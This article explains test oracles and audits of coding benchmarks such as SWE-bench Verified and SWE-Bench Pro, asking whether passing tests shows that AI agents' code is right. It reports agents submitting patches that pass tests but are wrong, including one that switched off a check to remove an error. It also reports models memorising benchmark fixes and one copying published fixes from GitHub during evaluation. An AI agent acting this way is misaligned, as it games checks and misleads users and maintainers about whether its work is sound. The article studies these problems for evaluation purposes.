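# Can automated tests make AI coding agents reliable for business software?

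## What is a test oracle, and what does a passed test show?

Automated software testing means running a program on chosen inputs while a second program compares its output with the expected output. Software companies rely on it because a computer can repeat thousands of these comparisons every time someone changes the code. In recent years, coding agents have made a growing share of those changes. These are AI systems that read and edit code, run commands and tests, and report when they consider a task done. Benchmarks grade an agent's code by running tests on it, and agents run tests as they work to decide whether they have finished. Whether a company can trust an agent with its invoices or payroll therefore depends a good deal on what a passed test shows.

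A test runs part of a program on an input and checks the result, and it either passes or fails. A test suite is a set of tests that run together. A specification describes what the program should do, in prose, examples, code or logic, and a defect is a fault that makes the program do something else. Programmers and agents usually submit a finished change as a pull request, which GitHub's *About pull requests* describes as a proposal to merge code changes from one branch (a separate line of work on the same code) into another. Colleagues can discuss the change before it becomes part of the project.

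The test oracle is whatever decides whether the program's behaviour is right. In the simplest tests it is just an expected value. Take a function, meaning a small named piece of a program, that works out what a customer owes after a percentage discount. The right version is one line of arithmetic:

```
amount_due = order_total - order_total * percent / 100
```

Suppose an agent writes this instead, and takes the percentage off as though it were a sum in dollars:

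```
amount_due = order_total - percent
```

Here are three tests that a programmer in a hurry might well write, and what each version returns.

| Order total | Discount | Expected | Right version | Wrong version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $100 | 10% | $90 | $90 | $90 |
| $100 | 25% | $75 | $75 | $75 |
| $40 | 0% | $40 | $40 | $40 |

The wrong version passes all three tests because 10% of $100 is $10. On a $200 order with 10% off, it charges $190 instead of $180, and no test in the suite has a $200 order. Every expected value in the table is correct, but the oracle doesn't cover the other orders a shop might receive.

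### Where the right answer comes from

Someone or something had to supply the expected result of $90. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (Barr, Harman and colleagues, 2015) sorts 694 publications from 1978 to 2012 into four groups by how they solve this problem: specified oracles, derived oracles, implicit oracles, and cases where only a person can judge.

A specified oracle checks behaviour against a formal specification, which is precise enough for a computer to apply. The specification need not cover everything the program does. For example, it could include an assertion, a condition inside the program that must hold whenever execution reaches it, requiring that the amount due never falls below zero. The wrong discount function violates that assertion on a $5 order with 10% off because it calculates minus $5, and nobody has to work out beforehand that the right answer is $4.50. However,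 few projects have formal specifications, and Barr and colleagues observe that those that exist go out of date quickly.

Testers who lack a specification can derive an oracle from something else. One option is a second version of the program, written by an independent team, because any disagreement between the two points to a fault in at least one. Another is a relation that must hold between two runs. For example, if the order doubles and the discount percentage stays the same, the amount due should double too. A function that subtracts a flat $10 instead of a percentage fails this check, because it returns $90 for a $100 order and $190 for a $200 one. The most common derived oracle is the program's own earlier behaviour. Regression testing, which looks for things that worked before a change and fail after it, treats the previous version as correct. Mughal and Bilal (2026) point out in *LLM-Based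 Test Oracles* that tests recording what the code does now will catch later changes but miss bugs that are already there.

Implicit oracles need no knowledge of the program's purpose. A crash is almost always wrong, whatever the programmer intended, though Barr and colleagues allow for systems whose job is to find crashes. Fuzzing tools feed a program huge numbers of random inputs and report the ones that crash it. They scale well, but as *Fail-Aware and Explainable Test Oracle Prediction* (2026) notes, they can miss silent errors of meaning. The wrong discount function overcharges on orders above $100 and undercharges on orders below that, but it never crashes.

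The remaining option is a human oracle, a person who looks at the output and decides whether it is correct. People are slow and expensive, and they also need information to judge by. Barr and colleagues describe an experiment in which paid strangers online judged test outcomes. It worked, but only when the strangers had enough documentation to tell right outputs from wrong ones. Engineers and users may also disagree about what behaviour is correct, since software development is partly a social process. For this reason, *Harden and Catch for Just-in-Time Assured LLM-Based Software Testing* (2025) rejects as unreasonable the assumption, made in much of the testing literature, that each system has one true oracle, even if nobody has written it down.

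The 2015 scheme has no category for answers that come from language models. A model can write the expected value or judge the output using only what it learned in training. Mughal and Bilal reviewed 83 studies of oracles that involve language models and found that just over half reach a verdict without a specification. Two tests can therefore look identical even though one encodes a written requirement and the other a model's guess. They advise looking for what one would cite to defend the verdict. For their example, a function that identifies leap years, one can cite the calendar rule, under which 1900 was not a leap year. But the rules in business software are a company's own choices, such as whether a discount also applies to shipping, so the oracle has to come from the company, whose own statement of the rule may be ambiguous.

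For some programs, nobody knows the correct answer in advance. *On Testing Non-Testable Programs* (Weyuker, 1982) describes software that people write in order to find the answer. A program that forecasts next year's warranty claims would be one example. Testers can still compare two independent versions of the program, or check whether the outputs of different runs relate to each other as they should, but they have no expected value to compare the output with.

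### What a pass leaves open

Even if the correct output were known for every input, tests could check only a sample of inputs. Dijkstra's classic statement of this limit, in *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), is that testing can show that bugs are present but never that they are absent. Dijkstra's example was a hardware multiplier for pairs of 27-bit numbers. Testing all 2^54 pairs, at some tens of microseconds each, would have taken more than 10,000 years. Any feasible set of tests would cover a negligible fraction of the pairs and could miss whole classes of critical cases. The difficulty grows with program size. Dijkstra reasoned that if each of N components is right with probability p, the whole program is right with a probability of roughly p^N. With 100 components at 99% each, that probability is about 37%.

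The essay *Testing can show the presence of bugs but not the absence* points out an exception to Dijkstra's line. If the possible inputs are finite, one can in principle test them all. The discount function nearly meets this condition. Order totals up to $10,000 in whole cents, with whole percentages from 0 to 100, make about 101 million combinations, which a laptop can run in minutes. But each result has to be compared with a correct answer, and the only practical way to get 101 million correct answers is to run a correct version of the function.

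An oracle can make two kinds of error. A false pass is wrong code that the oracle accepts, like the discount function above. A false rejection is right code that the oracle rejects, for example because a test requires the text "$90.00" when nobody asked for that format. (Researchers often write "false positive", but they use it for both errors. In *Harden and Catch*, where a positive is a test that fails, it means a false rejection; in much work on coding agents, where a positive is code that passes, it means a false pass.) A suite could avoid false passes by rejecting everything, or false rejections by accepting everything, but avoiding both at once is hard, and Barr and colleagues hold that oracles in general cannot do it.

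Both errors occur in practice. Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) audited SWE-Gym, a collection of repair tasks from public software projects, in *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* Each task gives the agent a description of a problem and grades its patch, or code change, with tests the agent cannot see while it works. In one task from pandas, a library for handling tables of data, a patch passed every test while ignoring an option that users can set. In another, from the data tool DVC, the tests relied on an internal routine that the problem description never named, so a correct fix without that routine would fail. Of the 2,001 tasks they judged, 55% had at least one test that rejects some correct fixes. Of 1,854 distinct patches that passed, 26.1% were wrong.

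Those figures come from the verdicts of two AI models, with executed code to support each verdict. Two of the human authors reviewed 15 of the supposed false passes without seeing the verdicts. One agreed that 10 were wrong and the other agreed on 12, which suggests some overcounting. But incomplete fixes were not counted, because a patch was classed as wrong only if a script showed it breaking something that had worked before. Another 37.3% of the passing patches remained undetermined.

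### How far to trust a pass

Suppose, for illustration, that a test suite passes 95% of correct code and 30% of incorrect code. The probability that a piece of code is correct once it has passed also depends on what share of the attempts were correct to begin with. Take 2,000 attempts at easy tasks, where 70% are correct, and 2,000 at hard tasks, where 5% are.

| | Right attempts | of which pass | Wrong attempts | of which pass | Share of passing code that is right |
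|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy tasks | 1,400 | 1,330 | 600 | 180 | 1,330 of 1,510, or 88% |
| Hard tasks | 100 | 95 | 1,900 | 570 | 95 of 665, or 14% |

With the same suite and the same error rates, a pass on an easy task is decent evidence and a pass on a hard one is probably a mistake. In general, if q is the share of attempts that are right, a the chance that right code passes and b the chance that wrong code passes, then the chance that passing code is right is

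qa / (qa + (1 − q)b).

This is Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for revising a probability in the light of evidence. A pass multiplies the odds that the code is right by a/b, here 95/30, or a little over three. On the easy tasks, that raises the odds from 7 to 3 to better than 7 to 1. On the hard tasks, it raises them from 1 to 19 to about 1 to 6, so the code is still probably wrong. For passing code to be as likely to be right on the hard tasks as on the easy ones, the suite would have to let through about 0.7% of wrong code instead of 30%.

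A passed test can also give no evidence that the code is correct. *CVeDRL* (2026) applies the same theorem to model-generated tests, some of which will have wrong expected values. A pass raises confidence in the code only if the probability that a test is valid exceeds 1/(1 + c), where c is the average share of the program's branches (its alternative routes) that the tests exercise. If the tests exercise half the branches, more than two thirds of the tests must be valid for a pass to raise confidence.

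The 30% in the example is a share of wrong code, while the error rates of 12% on easy tasks and 86% on hard ones are shares of passing code. Published error rates come in both kinds, often under the same name. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) reports shares of wrong code. A lax checker that accepted printed output passed 55 of 100 wrong programs, a stricter one that looked at the returned value passed 26, and hidden tests brought the number to zero. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) reports a share of passing code, and found only 4 wrong repairs among 216 that passed, or 1.85%. Its attempts started from nearly correct programs, and the paper's preferred explanation for the low rate is that the tests had only small errors to catch. Converting one kind of rate into the other requires knowing how many attempts were right. If a suite passes 26% of wrong code, the share of its passing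 code that is wrong could be 2% or 80%.

How much a passed test shows depends partly on how likely the model was to write correct code in the first place. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) give direct evidence of this in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*. They had models of varying ability attempt the same short programming problems many times, then ran the code that passed the original tests through a much larger suite. The weaker the model, the larger the share of its passing code that turned out to be wrong, in a nearly linear relation. The models are old now, but the paper's conclusion follows from arithmetic. If a strong model's first attempt is right more often than a weak model's passing code, the weak model cannot catch up by retrying until something passes, however long it runs.

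The rate of false passes is less clearly related to task difficulty than to model strength. Zhang and colleagues found false passes at every level of difficulty, making up between 19% and 36% of passing patches, a far narrower spread than the 12% and 86% above. The example keeps the suite's error rates fixed as tasks get harder, but each real task has its own tests, and those may be worse on hard tasks. *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* (2026) used an automated judge to flag tests that require more than the task description states in SWE-bench Verified, a widely used set of repair tasks. It flagged 85% of the tasks that none of the top 30 agents solved, and 5% of those that at least 90% solved. The flags may partly reflect other features of hard tasks, a limitation noted in the paper. But if they are even roughly right, some of those tasks look hard because their tests reject correct code, which also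 makes a pass weaker evidence that the code is right. If the suite in the example accepted only half of the right code on hard tasks, the share of passing code that is right would drop from 14% to 8%.

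## How do coding benchmarks decide that code is right, and how often are they wrong?

A coding benchmark is a set of programming tasks and a method for grading the answers. HumanEval, an early one from 2021, consists mostly of self-contained problems that a few lines of code can solve. The tasks in *SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang and colleagues, 2023) are closer to a programmer's daily work. The researchers collected about 90,000 pull requests from 12 popular open-source Python projects. They kept those that the project's maintainers (the people responsible for its code) had merged, that resolved an issue (a bug report or feature request on GitHub), and that changed the project's tests. They then ran the tests with and without each change, and kept only the cases where the change made at least one failing test pass. This left 2,294 tasks. Claude 2, the best model at the time, solved 1.96% of them.

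### One task from start to finish

OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) presents one task, from the Python algebra library sympy, as an example of a good one. A user had reported that kernS, a function that turns text into a formula, crashed on "(2*x)/(x-1)". According to the error message, the code used a variable named kern before giving it a value. The agent receives the text of the user's report and a copy of sympy from just before the human fix. It can read and edit the files, but it can't see that fix or the tests that came with it.

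When the agent has finished, the grading program adds the hidden tests to the agent's version of sympy and runs them. The new test for this issue comes down to one line:

```
assert kernS("(2*x)/(x-1)") == 2*x/(x-1)
```

The test fails unless this assertion holds. The line crashes on the old code and passes with the human fix, so SWE-bench lists the test as fail-to-pass. The grading program also runs pass-to-pass tests, which passed both before and after the human fix, to catch regressions. A typical task has about 50 of these. A task counts as resolved only if every test in both groups passes, with no partial credit. An agent's score is the percentage of tasks it resolves.

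The oracle in SWE-bench is therefore a few expected values that a programmer wrote to check one fix. About 60% of the tasks have only one fail-to-pass test. A patch that fixed kernS for this formula but left it crashing on similar ones would satisfy the line above.

### Right code that the tests reject

Other tasks are less fair to the agent. In scikit-learn, a machine-learning library, a user asked why a setting named copy had no effect. The hidden test requires the program to warn, with exact wording, that the setting is being phased out. The issue never mentions a warning, and the contributors agreed on the wording in a pull request discussion that the agent cannot read.

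OpenAI had 93 software developers screen 1,699 of the tasks for problems like this. Three developers looked at each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious fault. The developers flagged 61.1% of the tasks for tests that might reject valid solutions and 38.3% for vague descriptions, and the screening removed 68.3% overall. OpenAI took the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified from the remainder and published them in August 2024. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, scored 16% on the original benchmark and 33.2% on the new one. Scores also rose among tasks of similar difficulty, which suggests that the screening had removed impossible tasks and not just hard ones.

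The developers had to rate whether the tests would reject valid solutions, but they had no scale for whether the tests would accept wrong ones, only a box for other comments. The screening therefore did little to address false passes.

Even after screening, SWE-bench Verified contains some tasks whose tests reject correct code. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, written for the research organisation Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) estimate that 5% to 10% of the benchmark's tasks are flawed. They examined 40 of the tasks that none of five leading agents could solve, judged 14 invalid and extrapolated from there.

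After the best score on SWE-bench Verified rose only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, OpenAI re-examined the benchmark to find out whether the models or the tasks were holding back progress. *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently over 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. The reviewers found material flaws in 59.4% of the audited tasks. In 35.5%, the tests were too strict because they enforced details of one implementation. In 18.8%, the tests checked behaviour that the description never asked for. The remaining 5.1% had other faults.

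One test that is too strict comes from pylint, a tool that checks Python code for mistakes. The issue asks for pylint's diagrams to show the types that programmers have noted in their code. The human fix added a function named get_annotation, which the hidden tests import by name, but that name doesn't appear in the issue. An agent that solves the problem with a differently named function fails, because the test file stops with an import error before it checks any diagram.

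The example of unstated behaviour is another sympy task. The function nthroot_mod, which finds roots in modular arithmetic, missed one root in certain cases. The original pull request fixed that problem and two others, but the task description covers only the missing root. In OpenAI's runs, models often fixed the missing root but failed the tests for the other two problems.

The 59.4% applies only to the 138 tasks OpenAI audited, which it chose because o3 had trouble with them. Wu, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out in *Patch Correctness in Automated Program Repair* that a sample picked for failure can't give a rate for the full set. But at least 16.4% of the benchmark's 500 tasks are flawed, since OpenAI found 82 and didn't audit the other 362. That minimum is well above Brand and Denain's upper estimate. Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, *SWE-bench Verified*, now carries the label "Flawed".

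*Spec-Test Coverage Gap* covers all 500 tasks in the benchmark. Its two AI judges flagged 23% of them for tests that go beyond the task description. On tasks that human auditors had already sorted into good and bad, the judges flagged 89% of the bad ones and 4% of the good ones. One flagged task is to stop a date form in Django, a web framework, from crashing when someone enters an enormous year. The test requires the form to return exactly "0-0-0". The form already handles other invalid dates by returning what the user entered, but a fix that did the same here would fail the test even though it stopped the crash.

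The researchers also checked the flags by running code. They had a model loosen only the test requirements that the descriptions leave open, then reran 2,186 patches from the 30 leading submissions. These patches had failed the fail-to-pass tests of flagged tasks without causing regressions. With the looser tests, 61% passed, but some of those may be wrong, since loosening any test lets more code through. When the researchers had the model loosen tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of the patches that had failed the original versions passed. Many of the ones they inspected fixed the reported case but missed a closely related one.

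### Answers that the models had already seen

A model can also pass a test because it has memorized the answer. The 12 projects and their fixes are public, so both are likely to be in the text that companies use for training. OpenAI became suspicious when its model GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company had judged nearly impossible. The tests for one Django task depend on a new option named edit_only, which the description doesn't explicitly ask for. The model's written reasoning included the possibility that Django had added an option of that name in version 4.1 or 4.2.

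OpenAI then had GPT-5 question three models from different companies about every task in SWE-bench Verified, for up to 15 turns each, changing its approach as it went. Because GPT-5 could see the human fix, another model checked the strongest cases for whether GPT-5 had given too much away. GPT-5.2 wrote out one fix, including the exact new condition, from a fragment of the issue. Claude Opus 4.5 named the file and function that another fix had changed and quoted a comment from the code word for word. Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of a task's description and fix from the task's identifier alone. All three models had therefore seen at least some of the tasks. The audit doesn't include an estimate of how many points this added to their scores, and recall under questioning may not carry over fully to an agent writing a patch. Still, OpenAI stopped reporting results on SWE-bench Verified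 and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

Memory matters most where the tests are too strict. An agent that has never seen pylint's fix has no reason to name its function get_annotation, so a test that requires that name can fail a good programmer's work and pass a model that remembers the fix. OpenAI found evidence that, for this reason, models did better on problems they had seen before. Loosening the test would remove that advantage, but it wouldn't stop a model from reproducing the whole fix. Wu and colleagues therefore ask for separate checks of test quality and memorisation, since a new task can have weak tests and a model may have memorised the solution to a task with excellent ones.

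### The same faults in SWE-Bench Pro

SWE-Bench Pro was meant to be harder and fairer. Its public part has 731 tasks from 11 projects in several programming languages, and many of the tasks require changes to several files. People wrote requirements for each task so that the agent would have more than a user's bug report to work from. Leading models' scores rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

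OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, published in July 2026, audited this benchmark too. An automated filter used the instructions, the tests and some failed attempts to flag 286 suspicious tasks. AI agents that could run the code then investigated those tasks, and a researcher made the final decision on each. This review found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. Five engineers reviewed each suspicious task separately and found 249 broken, or 34.1%. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the benchmark was broken and withdrew its recommendation. Neither review covered the 445 tasks that the filter had let through, so both figures leave out any broken tasks among them.

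In one of the broken tasks, the agent must write the entries of a table of contents as text. The instructions specify the layout down to single characters, and their example has one space before the first vertical bar. The hidden tests require two spaces, so an agent that follows the instructions exactly will fail.

The engineers and the AI agents disagreed most about tests that check too little. Engineers chose this as the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, and the agents chose it in 4.1%. Failed attempts may lead an investigator to a test that is too strict, but not to one that is too lax, because a lax test lets wrong code pass.

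*SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) describes an attempt to repair the benchmark. 23 engineers spent 404 hours working through the tasks that automated audits had flagged, and a final review covered the whole set. In total, the project repaired 391 tasks and removed 89. The table counts each task under its main fault.

| Fault | Repaired | Removed | Usual effect on scores |
|---|---|---|---|
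| Tests require something the instructions don't state | 119 | 22 | Lowers them |
| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 | Lowers them |
| Grading program or computer set-up is at fault | 228 | 19 | Lowers them |
| Instructions give away part of the answer | 18 | 4 | Raises them |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 | Mostly raises them |
| Other | 15 | 6 | Unclear |

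These 480 tasks are 66% of the benchmark, more than twice OpenAI's estimate, but the two figures measure different things. Dan and colleagues counted a task as repaired if they had changed any of its own files, and for 223 tasks the only such change was to files used in grading. Some of those edits only prevented many unnecessary tests from running.

Scores rose after the repairs. In one task, the instructions were to fall back on the name of an application's folder, so agents reported "Sample.app", but the test required "Sample". No system had solved this task before the repair, which added an instruction to drop the ".app" ending. All five systems in the comparison solved it afterward. The best system, Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code, resolves 99.4% of the 642 remaining tasks.

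It is less certain how much of that 99.4% is correct code, because the repairs mainly addressed false rejections. When a task's instructions were revised, a second engineer who had seen neither the original task nor the human fix had to solve it from the text alone. The revision was accepted only if that engineer's solution passed the hidden tests. This shows that someone can pass by following the instructions, but not that the tests would reject wrong code. When the engineers noticed tests that would accept wrong code, they nearly always removed the task instead of writing new tests. One removed task asked for a cache, which stores data for quick reuse, and its tests would have passed a cache that never stored anything.

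Models can also remember the fixes from training, since the fixes are older than the models. Dan and colleagues could not prevent this, but they could stop agents from looking up the answers. With open internet access, one leading model copied the published fix from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved. When GitHub was blocked, it solved only 237 of those 351.

### Wrong code that the tests accept

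Finding incorrect patches that pass a benchmark takes a better check than the benchmark's own tests. SWE-bench runs only the test files that the original pull request changed, so an agent can break something elsewhere and still pass. In *Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?*, Wang, Pradel and Liu (2025) first ran each project's full existing test suite on three agents' patches that had passed SWE-bench Verified, and 7.8% of the patches failed.

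A language model then wrote tests to find inputs on which the agent's patch behaved differently from the human fix, which served as the reference. It found such inputs for 29.6% of the patches. In one sympy task, sympy raised an error about imaginary coordinates when creating a point whose coordinates were real numbers. The human fix corrected the faulty check, but the agent's patch turned the check off in the mode where the error occurred. This removed the error but also made sympy accept points with imaginary coordinates in that mode.

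A patch that behaves differently from the human fix isn't always wrong, because the issue may allow both behaviours. Wang and colleagues inspected 77 of the patches that differed. They judged 22 to be certainly wrong and four to be right, and couldn't decide about the other 51. They combined these results with the failures in the full test suites and estimated that false passes had raised the agents' scores by about six percentage points. That estimate counts none of the undecided patches as wrong.

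Another approach is to add tests to the benchmark itself. In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) had a language model write extra tests for each task and looked for agents' patches that gave different results from the human fix. Two of the researchers then reviewed each disagreement. One task, from the charting library seaborn, concerns a function that should cope with missing data. The original test removed the same rows from both columns of a table. When a new test removed a value from only one column, an agent's patch that had passed the original test stopped with an error.

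UTBoost also found a bug in the grading program, which reads the results from the log that the tests print. If a log entry ran over two lines, the program could mistake a comment for the name of a test. Fixing the bug exposed 79 wrong patches that SWE-bench Verified had accepted, and the new tests exposed 92, for a total of 169 after allowing for overlap. After these corrections, 11 of 45 agents changed rank, and the top two, which had scored 55% and 54.2%, tied at 53.6%.

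Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-ABS*, searched for gaps in the tests more aggressively. Their system first works out which parts of the program the human fix affects, and a model writes tests for any of those parts that the existing tests don't reach. The model then writes plausible but deliberately wrong patches that still pass the tests, and adds a new test to catch each one. Some of the patches meant to be wrong turn out to behave just like the human fix. If the tests reject one of those, the model loosens the tests.

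SWE-ABS tested patches from the top 30 agents at the end of 2025 and found at least one false pass in 251 of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified. The leading agent's score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%, which moved it from first place to fifth. The next table compares these results with those of UTBoost's tests on the same patches.

| Extra tests | Accepted patches that now fail | Average fall in score | Agents that changed rank |
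|---|---|---|---|
| UTBoost | 105 of 11,041 (1.0%) | 0.7 points | 24 of 30 |
| SWE-ABS, without 53 tasks whose new tests were too strict | 1,683 of 11,041 (15.2%) | 11.2 points | 25 of 30 |
| SWE-ABS, after the researchers corrected those tests | 2,184 of 11,041 (19.8%) | 14.6 points | 30 of 30 |

The changes in rank are a poor measure of how serious the errors were. Agents near the top of the list have such similar scores that an average fall of 0.7 points changed the ranks of 24 of them.

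A stronger test can easily become too strict. After generating the new tests, the researchers inspected all 500 tasks by hand and found the 53 in the table, whose tests required some peculiarity of the human fix. They revised or removed those requirements. But it isn't always clear whether a check is necessary or excessive, even in the paper's leading example. Django has to hand a database password to another program in a form that accepts only text. The human fix converts the password to text first, and 25 agents' patches didn't. All 25 passed the original test, which used a text password, but they fail the new one, which uses a number. SWE-ABS treats the conversion as part of the requirement, yet the issue, as the paper summarises it, asks only for a different way of calling the other program. The new test is wrong if nobody was supposed to use a number as a password.

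The finding that many of the rejected patches are shallow has better support. The researchers studied 100 of them and attributed 47 of the failures to faulty logic and 35 to incomplete fixes that handled the main case but missed others. Harder tasks didn't have better tests, either. On a sample of 150 tasks from the original SWE-Bench Pro, the new tests lowered scores by 16.5 points on average, slightly more than on SWE-bench Verified.

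Wu and colleagues examined 33 studies and audits of how researchers judge patches, going back to the repair programs that preceded language models. They chose not to combine the results into one overall rate of wrong patches because the studies used different patches and defined "correct" differently. They also point out that if the patches stay the same and every test must pass, adding tests, good or bad, can only reduce the number of accepted patches or leave it unchanged. A lower score after adding tests therefore doesn't prove that the rejected patches were wrong, and one has to check where the new expected values came from.

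People don't always agree on whether a patch is correct. In one study covered by Wu and colleagues, 35 professional developers assessed 189 patches, with five judgments for each patch. All five judgments were the same for 118 patches, or 62%. The developers were not the software's maintainers, who may have different standards for accepting a change.

Another limit is that UTBoost, SWE-ABS and the comparison by Wang and colleagues all rely on an existing human fix, which a company won't have for a new problem in its own code. Wu and colleagues say that something else has to take the place of that fix, such as a written requirement, the behaviour that should stay the same, or a maintainer's review. They recommend that anyone testing a method of checking patches report how many wrong patches it catches, how many right ones it keeps, how many it leaves undecided and what the checking costs.

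### Why a single factor cannot correct a score

False rejections lower a benchmark score, and false passes raise it. In the terms of the earlier formula, where q is the share of right attempts and a and b are the chances that right and wrong code pass, the score is

score = qa + (1 − q)b.

Tests that are too strict reduce a, while tests that are too lax increase b. Solving for the share of attempts that are really right gives

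q = (score − b) / (a − b).

A benchmark score alone isn't enough to work out how often an agent's code was correct, because tests can fail correct code and pass wrong code. Suppose an agent scores 75%. If the tests pass 95% of correct code and 30% of wrong code, the agent was right on 69% of the tasks. If they pass 80% of correct code and 10% of wrong code, it was right on 93%.

The errors can also cancel out, leaving a score that is accurate by luck. Suppose an agent gets 80 of 100 tasks right, but the tests reject ten of the right answers and accept ten of the wrong ones. The score is still 80%, but the verdict is wrong on 20 tasks, and one in eight of the accepted patches is faulty. The score may be good enough for someone choosing between agents, but not for someone about to install the accepted patches.

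Researchers have measured both effects on SWE-bench Verified. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS lowered scores by 14.6 points on average. The looser tests in *Spec-Test Coverage Gap* would raise the score of each of the top 30 submissions by 6.6 to 12 points, or 33 to 60 tasks, if every newly passing patch were correct. The two figures can't be combined into a true score, because they come from leaderboards at different dates and the second is an upper bound. The two kinds of repair can also conflict, since a loosened test may accept a patch that a strengthened test was written to reject.

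The size of the error also depends on the agent. SWE-ABS lowered the leading agent's score by 16.6 points and the runner-up's by 12, which put the runner-up in first place. Strict tests lower an agent's score less if it remembers the human fixes than if it works out its own solutions, and lax tests raise the score more if the agent tends to fix only the reported case. The stronger tests changed the rank of all 30 agents, and the looser tests would change the rank of 28 of the 30, so multiplying every score by the same factor, which keeps the agents in order, would not correct the error.

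## Would the people who own the software accept code that passes?

In an open-source project, a maintainer still has to agree to merge a patch that passes its tests. In paid work, a client has to accept the result. Either can reject code that passes, for reasons besides bugs. A maintainer who must look after the code for years may refuse a change that works but is hard to read. A client may never see the code but can tell when the finished product isn't what they ordered.

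### Maintainers review patches that passed

In March 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, published a study of how maintainers judge patches that pass SWE-bench Verified. It recruited two maintainers of scikit-learn, one of Sphinx, which produces documentation, and one of pytest, which runs tests. Together they reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests covering 95 of the benchmark's 500 tasks. The patches came from GPT-5 and four versions of Claude, the newest of which was Claude Sonnet 4.5.

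The maintainers reviewed the patches on GitHub, and METR didn't tell them who had written each one. They either accepted the patch or requested changes, and gave their main reason. METR asked them to overlook missing tests because the agents hadn't been told to write any. In the main results, METR counted a patch as rejected if it failed the benchmark's tests.

Maintainers don't always agree with each other or with their own past decisions. To allow for this, METR mixed in 47 human patches that the projects had already merged, and the maintainers accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided each agent's acceptance rate by 0.68, so an agent with 34% of its patches accepted would score 50%. On this adjusted scale, acceptance was 24.2 percentage points below the test score on average, with a standard error of 2.7.

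METR concluded that maintainers would not merge roughly half of the patches that passed the tests. The agents passed the tests on about 56% of the tasks, so the adjusted loss of 24.2 percentage points is a little over two fifths of what passed. The unadjusted loss is larger, and LeadDev's *AI-generated code passes far more automated tests than human* (2026) puts the rejected share at between half and two thirds.

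The adjustment is uncertain because it relies on only 47 human patches. The true acceptance rate for such patches could be anywhere from about 54% to 80%, and METR's margins of error don't include this uncertainty. Depending on the true rate, the agent with 34% of its patches accepted would have an adjusted score between 43% and 63%. The maintainers may also have recognised some of the human patches, which would raise the baseline and make the agents look worse. The gap also varied between projects, from 18 points for scikit-learn to 43 for pytest. Since pytest had only one reviewer, the difference could come from the project or the reviewer.

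But the result doesn't depend on maintainers rejecting patches over small details. METR also asked them how close each patch was to being mergeable. About 85% of the human patches were at least 80% of the way there. By that lower standard, the agents' scores still fell to roughly half.

### Why maintainers turned patches down

Some rejected patches were false passes, because they either didn't fix the reported problem or fixed it but broke other code. Others worked but were long-winded or ignored the project's conventions, and the tests weren't written to measure code quality. "Roughly half" is therefore not an estimate of how often the tests were wrong. The stronger tests in SWE-ABS, which rejected about 20% of the patches that the original tests had accepted, come closer to measuring that, although they covered different agents and had errors of their own.

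Maintainers' reasons for rejecting passing patches changed as the models improved. Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests much more often than Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but maintainers also found more passing patches that didn't do what they were supposed to. Claude Opus 4 passed more often still, but its acceptance rate rose little because maintainers rejected the additional passing patches over quality. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved mostly on quality, where GPT-5 was well behind the Anthropic models.

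Simon Ritter of Azul, a company that makes a Java platform, told LeadDev that good and bad style are a matter of the maintainer's opinion. Maintainers turned down 32% of human patches that had already been merged, which gives his view some support. Ritter also noted that maintainers rarely rejected a patch for breaking other code, and suggested that projects where this happened might have too few tests. More tests could catch broken features, but not working code that is hard to read.

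METR cautions that the study doesn't show that agents are unable to write code that maintainers would merge. Each agent had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human contributor usually revises a change after review. Better instructions might also have fixed many of the quality problems. The reviewers worked without the automated checks that a project normally runs on a pull request. The newest model in the study is now more than a year old.

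The evidence that the gap is widening is weak. Acceptance rose 9.6 points a year more slowly than test scores, with a standard error of 5.5. Among models that were the best available at release, the difference was 4.1 points with a standard error of 12.1, which is compatible with no difference. For scikit-learn, acceptance rose faster than test scores.

### Why METR found so few false rejections

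In a pilot and a later check, METR also had maintainers review 31 patches that had failed the tests, covering 27 issues. They found only one issue where the tests had rejected a valid patch. OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified found far more faults, but it covered only tasks that o3 had trouble with, where unfair tests are bound to be common.

The two also counted different things. OpenAI counted a task against the benchmark if its tests could reject a correct solution, whether or not any agent had written one. METR counted only patches that had failed but that a maintainer would still merge, so a working patch in poor style didn't count. And 27 issues are so few that, even if they had been a random sample, one in 27 would be compatible with a true rate as high as 19%, which is above the 16.4% minimum from OpenAI's audit.

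### Grading code by whether a maintainer would merge it

Hiring maintainers to read every patch is slow, so the coding company Cognition tried to write their standards down in advance in its benchmark FrontierCode, released in June 2026. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes how more than 20 open-source developers built tasks from projects they maintain and spent over 40 hours on each. The agent receives a short description and the project's guidelines on testing and style, and has to work out the rest as a new contributor would. The grading program then checks several aspects of the change.

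| Question | How the grading program checks |
|---|---|
| Does the change solve the problem? | It runs hidden tests. On open-ended tasks, a language model first adapts the tests or the code so that they fit together. |
| Does the rest of the project still work? | It runs the project's own build and style checks, along with other commands. |
| Are the agent's own tests any good? | It runs them on the old code, where they have to fail. |
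| Does the change stay within its scope? | It checks which files changed and by how much, sometimes with a language model. |
| Is the code well written? | A language model reviews it against written criteria. |

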